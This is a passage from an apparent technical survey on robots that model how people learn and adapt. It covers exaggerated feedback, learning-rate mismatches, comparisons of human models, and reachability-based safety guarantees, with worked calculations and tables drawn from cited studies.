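| Exaggerating by −e, after three | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No exaggeration, after three | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

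When a beginner expects no lag from the arm that stops 10 cm short, a robot that assumes a learning rate of 0.2 shows them a lag of 50 cm. If the beginner's rate is 0.5, they then expect a lag of 25 cm. The robot tries to correct this by making the arm go 50 cm too far, after which the beginner expects it to overshoot by 12.5 cm.

Real people probably wouldn't follow the arm this far. Patton and colleagues' participants became more cautious when the display magnified their errors about threefold, and most people would think an arm behaving like this was broken.

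If the robot overestimates a person's learning rate, the error still shrinks, but more slowly. If it underestimates the rate by more than half, the error grows. Exaggerating by −e, which is the same as assuming a rate of 0.5, leaves an error of (1 − 2η)e. This is smaller in size than e for every rate η between 0 and 1, but anyone with a rate above two-thirds would be closer to the truth after a movement without exaggeration.

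For the errors to grow, the robot must also check the person's belief after each movement without ever updating the learning rate it assumes. A robot that exaggerated once, assumed this had worked and then stopped exaggerating would mislead the person less. The beginner with a rate of 0.5 would still overshoot, but their error would then halve with every movement.

### Mismatches that a smaller exaggeration can't fix

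The table-clearing planner was built on the assumption that one accident would teach people about every action. This assumption misjudged how people generalize as well as how fast they learn. Gentler teaching wouldn't have fixed the generalization error, because people had not yet seen the failure they needed to learn from.

The rule itself changed for the drivers who stopped yielding. A robot could have measured their responses perfectly in the first week and still been wrong about them in the second, because its own merging would have changed how they responded.

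When people learn at different rates, a bad model can look good because their errors cancel out in the average. Suppose half of a group learns at a rate of 0.1 and half at 0.5. After one movement, a robot that assumes the average rate, 0.3, leaves the slow learners with two-thirds of their original error and the fast learners with an equally large error in the opposite direction, so the group's average error is zero. Tian and colleagues fitted one rule to 12 people and used it to teach 10 others, so their robot could have faced a milder version of this problem.

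People may also reason about why the robot acts as it does. Tian and colleagues assume that people don't, and say this assumption suits someone who is unaware of how the robot is guiding them. But someone who has worked out that the robot doubles the lag may halve the lag they see. They then treat a 20 cm lag as 10 cm, so exaggerating doesn't help. When the robot goes back to showing the true 10 cm, this person's estimate moves towards 5 cm. The people who had outlasted the table-turning robot seem to have reasoned this way when they expected it to back down in the hallway.

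A robot that observes only a person's behavior often has trouble telling how its model of that person is wrong. For example, a change in how hard someone pushes the joystick may reflect a new belief or just a new preference.

### The models side by side

The main models differ in what they treat as changing, and in how long they give it to change.

| Model | State | Update rule | What the robot observes | Timescale | Tested on |
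|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table turning | The way of turning the table that the person follows, and a fixed α | The person switches to the robot's way with probability α | Which way the person pushes | Steps within one task | 69 people online |
| Trust | Trust from 1 to 7 | Linear, with separate coefficients for each object and outcome | Whether the person steps in | After each object | 201 people online, 20 in a laboratory |
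| Payoffs | Which of the robot's actions the person understands | The person learns one action's payoffs with probability α | The person's replies, and sometimes their answers to questions | Three rounds | 60 people |
| Teleoperation | The person's estimate of the arm's physics | A neural network fitted to 12 other people | Hand commands and the arm's position | Every time step, for a few minutes | 10 people |
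| LILI | Eight numbers with no assigned meaning | A neural network trained on earlier encounters | The robot's own observations, actions and rewards | Between encounters | One expert player, with influence switched off |
| Two-level driving model | The driver's strategy and response rules | The strategy changes quickly and the rules slowly | Both cars' positions and actions | 30 encounters in each setting | 20 drivers in a simulator |
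| BAIT | What the driver expects of the car, and the driver's strategy | A moving average with a rate of 0.25 | The driver's actions and the gap between the cars | Every second, over 20 merges | 30 drivers in a simulator |
| Adaptive cursor | The person's action | The person finds the lowest cost | The cursor's position | Trials of 20 to 40 seconds | 20 people online in each main experiment |

Of the planners that model how people change, only the table-turning robot and the two-level driving model estimate how readily a particular person changes. The others use a rule chosen by the designers or learned from training data in advance, although Tian and colleagues' network can take a person's earlier commands into account.

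### Realistic models and useful ones

Designers need a way to choose a model of people before they test a robot on real people. The obvious choice is the model that most closely matches recorded human behavior. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot also learns best by practicing with that model.

The researchers built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of people handing over an object. Some used fixed formulas, and others were neural networks that imitated recordings. Two of the driving models accelerated and steered at random. The researchers trained a separate robot policy with each model. They then tested each policy on every model for the same task, using versions of the models fitted to different recordings.

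They scored each measure of realism by its regret, which is 0 if the measure picks the best practice partner and 1 if it picks the worst. No measure was reliable across both tasks. The Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how far generated behavior is from real data, picked the worst of the six handover partners every time. A measure called density was almost perfect for handovers, but for driving it often did badly when a neural network had first compressed the movements into a short list of numbers.

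Policies sometimes did better when they had practised with a different driving model from the one used in the test. The policy that had practised with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested with that same model. Policies that had practised with five of the other models did better in the same test.

Three of those five were neural networks that imitated the recordings. They drove poorly, with crash rates between 45% and 63%, while the formula-based drivers almost never crashed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners can make a policy more robust, as long as their behavior has some structure. The random drivers crashed more than 90% of the time, and the robot learned little from them.

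The overall ranking of partners depends on an unusual mix of test drivers. Jiang and colleagues averaged each driving policy's reward over all eight driver models, five of which crash at least 45% of the time, so practice with erratic drivers helps more in that test than it might on a real motorway. The result with the Intelligent Driver Model is stronger evidence because the policies faced only calm drivers there.

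The study involved no live people, and its simulated partners learned nothing about the robot, so it can't show which models of learning are most useful. But the calculation above suggests that the same gap between accuracy and usefulness can exist for these models. If most people learn at a rate of 0.2 and a few at 0.5, a model that assumes 0.2 predicts most people correctly, yet planning with it makes the fast learners' errors grow. Planning with a model that assumes 0.5 improves everyone's beliefs, even though the model is wrong about most people.

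### Revising the estimate during use

A robot that can see its correction overshoot has the information it needs to fix its assumed rate. Rearranging the formula for the remaining error gives

η = η̂·(1 − new error/old error)

Suppose a correction is meant to bring an error of 1 to zero, assuming the person learns at a rate of 0.2. If the error becomes −0.5 instead, it has changed by 1.5 times the expected amount, so the person's real rate is 0.3. The next correction can use that rate and be exact.

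Measurement errors make a person's learning rate harder to estimate as teaching succeeds. If the robot misjudges the person's new belief by 0.1 when the old error was 1, its estimate of the rate is off by only 0.02. If the old error was 0.1, the estimate is off by 0.2, which is as large as the assumed rate. The robot can therefore best estimate the rate during the first few movements, while the person is still badly mistaken.

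Until then, the robot can plan for several learning rates at once. Sagheb and colleagues point out that a robot using their framework can keep a distribution over several models of the person instead of committing to one. In the group with rates of 0.1 and 0.5, a robot that assumes the average rate exaggerates by 2.3 times the error, but exaggerating by 1.3 times the error minimizes the expected squared error. The smaller exaggeration leaves the slow learners with an error of 0.77 and the fast ones with −0.15, so the robot can easily tell them apart for the next movement.

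BAIT updates its estimate of a driver's belief every second, but not the rate at which it assumes that belief changes. If a driver starts out 80% sure that the car will give way, BAIT's planner predicts that this will fall to 19% after the car pushes in for five seconds. If the driver's real rate is 0.05 instead of the assumed 0.25, it falls only to 62%. The driver may then keep closing a gap that the planner predicted they would leave open. The filter can detect the error from the driver's actions, but only after the car has begun to act on the wrong forecast. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on its structured model of the driver.

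### Which beliefs are possible

Reachability analysis, a method from control engineering, computes every state a system could reach within a given time under any allowed inputs. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) applies it to learning, with the robot as the learner. The state is the robot's estimate of a person's goal or preferences, and the inputs are the person's movements, which change that estimate.

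The analysis treats the person as if they were steering the robot's estimate. It gives the shortest time in which the robot could learn the truth if the person tries to help, and the longest time if the person tries to hinder.

Suppose a robot car assigns equal probability to an oncoming driver going straight or turning left, and must reach 90% confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1. The driver is going straight. If every plausible movement is between 1.5 and 4 times as likely from a driver going straight as from one turning, the car needs between two and six observations.

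The worst case depends heavily on which movements count as plausible. If the driver may do anything, they can prevent the car from ever inferring their goal. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore excluded movements that were too unlikely given the driver's goal. In their driving simulations, the cutoff was a probability of 0.27.

They used the worst-case time to plan a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. The robot car first guards against both possibilities, then commits to one. The table gives averages for simulations in which the robot car started with no preference between the two.

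| When the robot car commits | Distance left to its goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.9 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 seconds, a rule of thumb | 6.1 m | −0.76 m, a collision |
| After the worst-case learning time | 3.4 m | 0.55 m |

The car got much closer to its goal when it waited for the worst-case time than when it guarded against both possibilities throughout, and its average gap was only slightly smaller. But the gaps varied between runs by more than these averages, so the averages alone don't show that every run was free of collisions.

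Bajcsy and colleagues also studied how quickly a robot could detect that its model of a person was wrong. In a simulated bookstore, the robot expected a person to walk to the door. In the best case, it needed 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started, to become 90% sure that its model didn't fit. Detection was slowest when the person started in a cramped corner, where every path that avoided the shelves was compatible with heading for the door. It also took longer if the robot started out confident in its model.

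A designer could run the same kind of analysis on a person's beliefs. Suppose a beginner expects no lag, the true lag is 10 cm, and the beginner's learning rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and could change between movements. After three movements that show the true lag, the beginner expects a lag between 2.7 and 8.75 cm. If the robot instead shows a 20 cm lag twice and then the true lag, the beginner expects between 4.4 and 14.5 cm.

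The designer could then require that the beginner never expects more than 12 cm. The robot may show up to 24 cm on the first movement, because even the fastest learner's expectation moves only halfway to what the robot shows. The robot that assumed a rate of 0.2 would have begun with 50 cm. After the first movement, the beginner may expect 12 cm, so the robot can't show more than 12 cm unless the beginner's behavior indicates that they expect less.

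### Guarantees that depend on the person

Reachability analysis can also guarantee physical safety, but only for people who behave within the assumed limits. In *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a self-driving car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A planner that always allows for both must keep far from the person, because a Segway rider can cover much more ground. The paper's planner instead temporarily ignores a possibility when its probability falls below a threshold, while allowing for it to become likely again.

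The guarantee depends on the inference hypothesis, which requires that whenever a person acts, the car has already assigned at least the threshold probability to a type of person who could act that way. The hypothesis doesn't otherwise restrict what people do.

With a threshold of 20%, the car had no failures in 1,000 simulated crossings and took 4.7 seconds on average. The planner that always allowed for both types also had no failures but took 6.3 seconds. Hu and colleagues then simulated people who could act like a type that the car had assigned a probability of only 5%. The car's failure rate rose to 3.3%, while the more cautious planner still had no failures.

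In a larger version of the problem, exact calculation was impossible, so Hu and colleagues trained the policies by reinforcement learning, which gave no guarantees. They tested the policies on a simulated adversary that understood how the car learned. In one run, the adversary switched between walking and riding movements to hide its type, and the car swerved to make the adversary reveal it. The car failed in 5.7% of runs when the adversary respected the inference hypothesis and in 36.4% when it didn't. The cautious policy failed in 8.1% of the second group of runs, but it usually ran out of time, with about 84% of runs ending in failure or a timeout.

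Few people on the street try to cause a collision. When the simulated people were walking or riding somewhere, a little imperfectly, the policy that learned failed in 0.5% of runs and the cautious policy failed in 5.2%. So when policies are only approximate, the cautious one isn't necessarily safer.

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, extended this approach to influence. A person and a robot arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person wants a different kind of object from the robot's and will change targets if the robot seems to be reaching for the same kind. The robot can use this to clear its path, but it is trained to do so only when it could still stay safe if the person didn't cooperate.

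To plan for that, the robot predicts the person's likely responses to its intended movement and prepares for the worst of them. With people who respond as expected, it reached an object in 1.9 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for a robot that assumed the person could do anything. The collision rates were 1.9% and 1.4% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 1,000 runs.

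Pandya and colleagues then changed the simulated person without retraining the robot. With people who never changed targets, the collision rate was 1.8%, so relying on influence caused no extra collisions when the influence failed. With people who deliberately went for whichever target the robot seemed to want, the rate doubled to 3.8%. The robot had never seen this behavior in training, and the range of behavior it predicted often didn't include it.

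In his 2025 thesis, Pandya also applies influence-aware safety to conversations with language models, where a failure can mean that a shopper goes over budget. For the tabletop robot and Hu and colleagues' car, only physical failures, such as collisions, count. Either could therefore be safe by that standard while leaving someone with a false idea of what it can do. The mathematics also allows a designer to count a badly mistaken belief as a failure, as in the example with the 12 cm limit. The robot would then need a model of how the person learns, and the guarantee would hold only for people who learn within that model's limits.

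When a stubborn person keeps reaching for the same bottle, the tabletop robot backs off and picks another object. Over many encounters this could teach people to hold out, as the table-turning robot's yielding seems to have done, but the simulations didn't test this because each run was a single encounter. If people did learn to hold out, the robot would gradually lose its influence over them, though the collision rate with stubborn people suggests it would stay about as safe.
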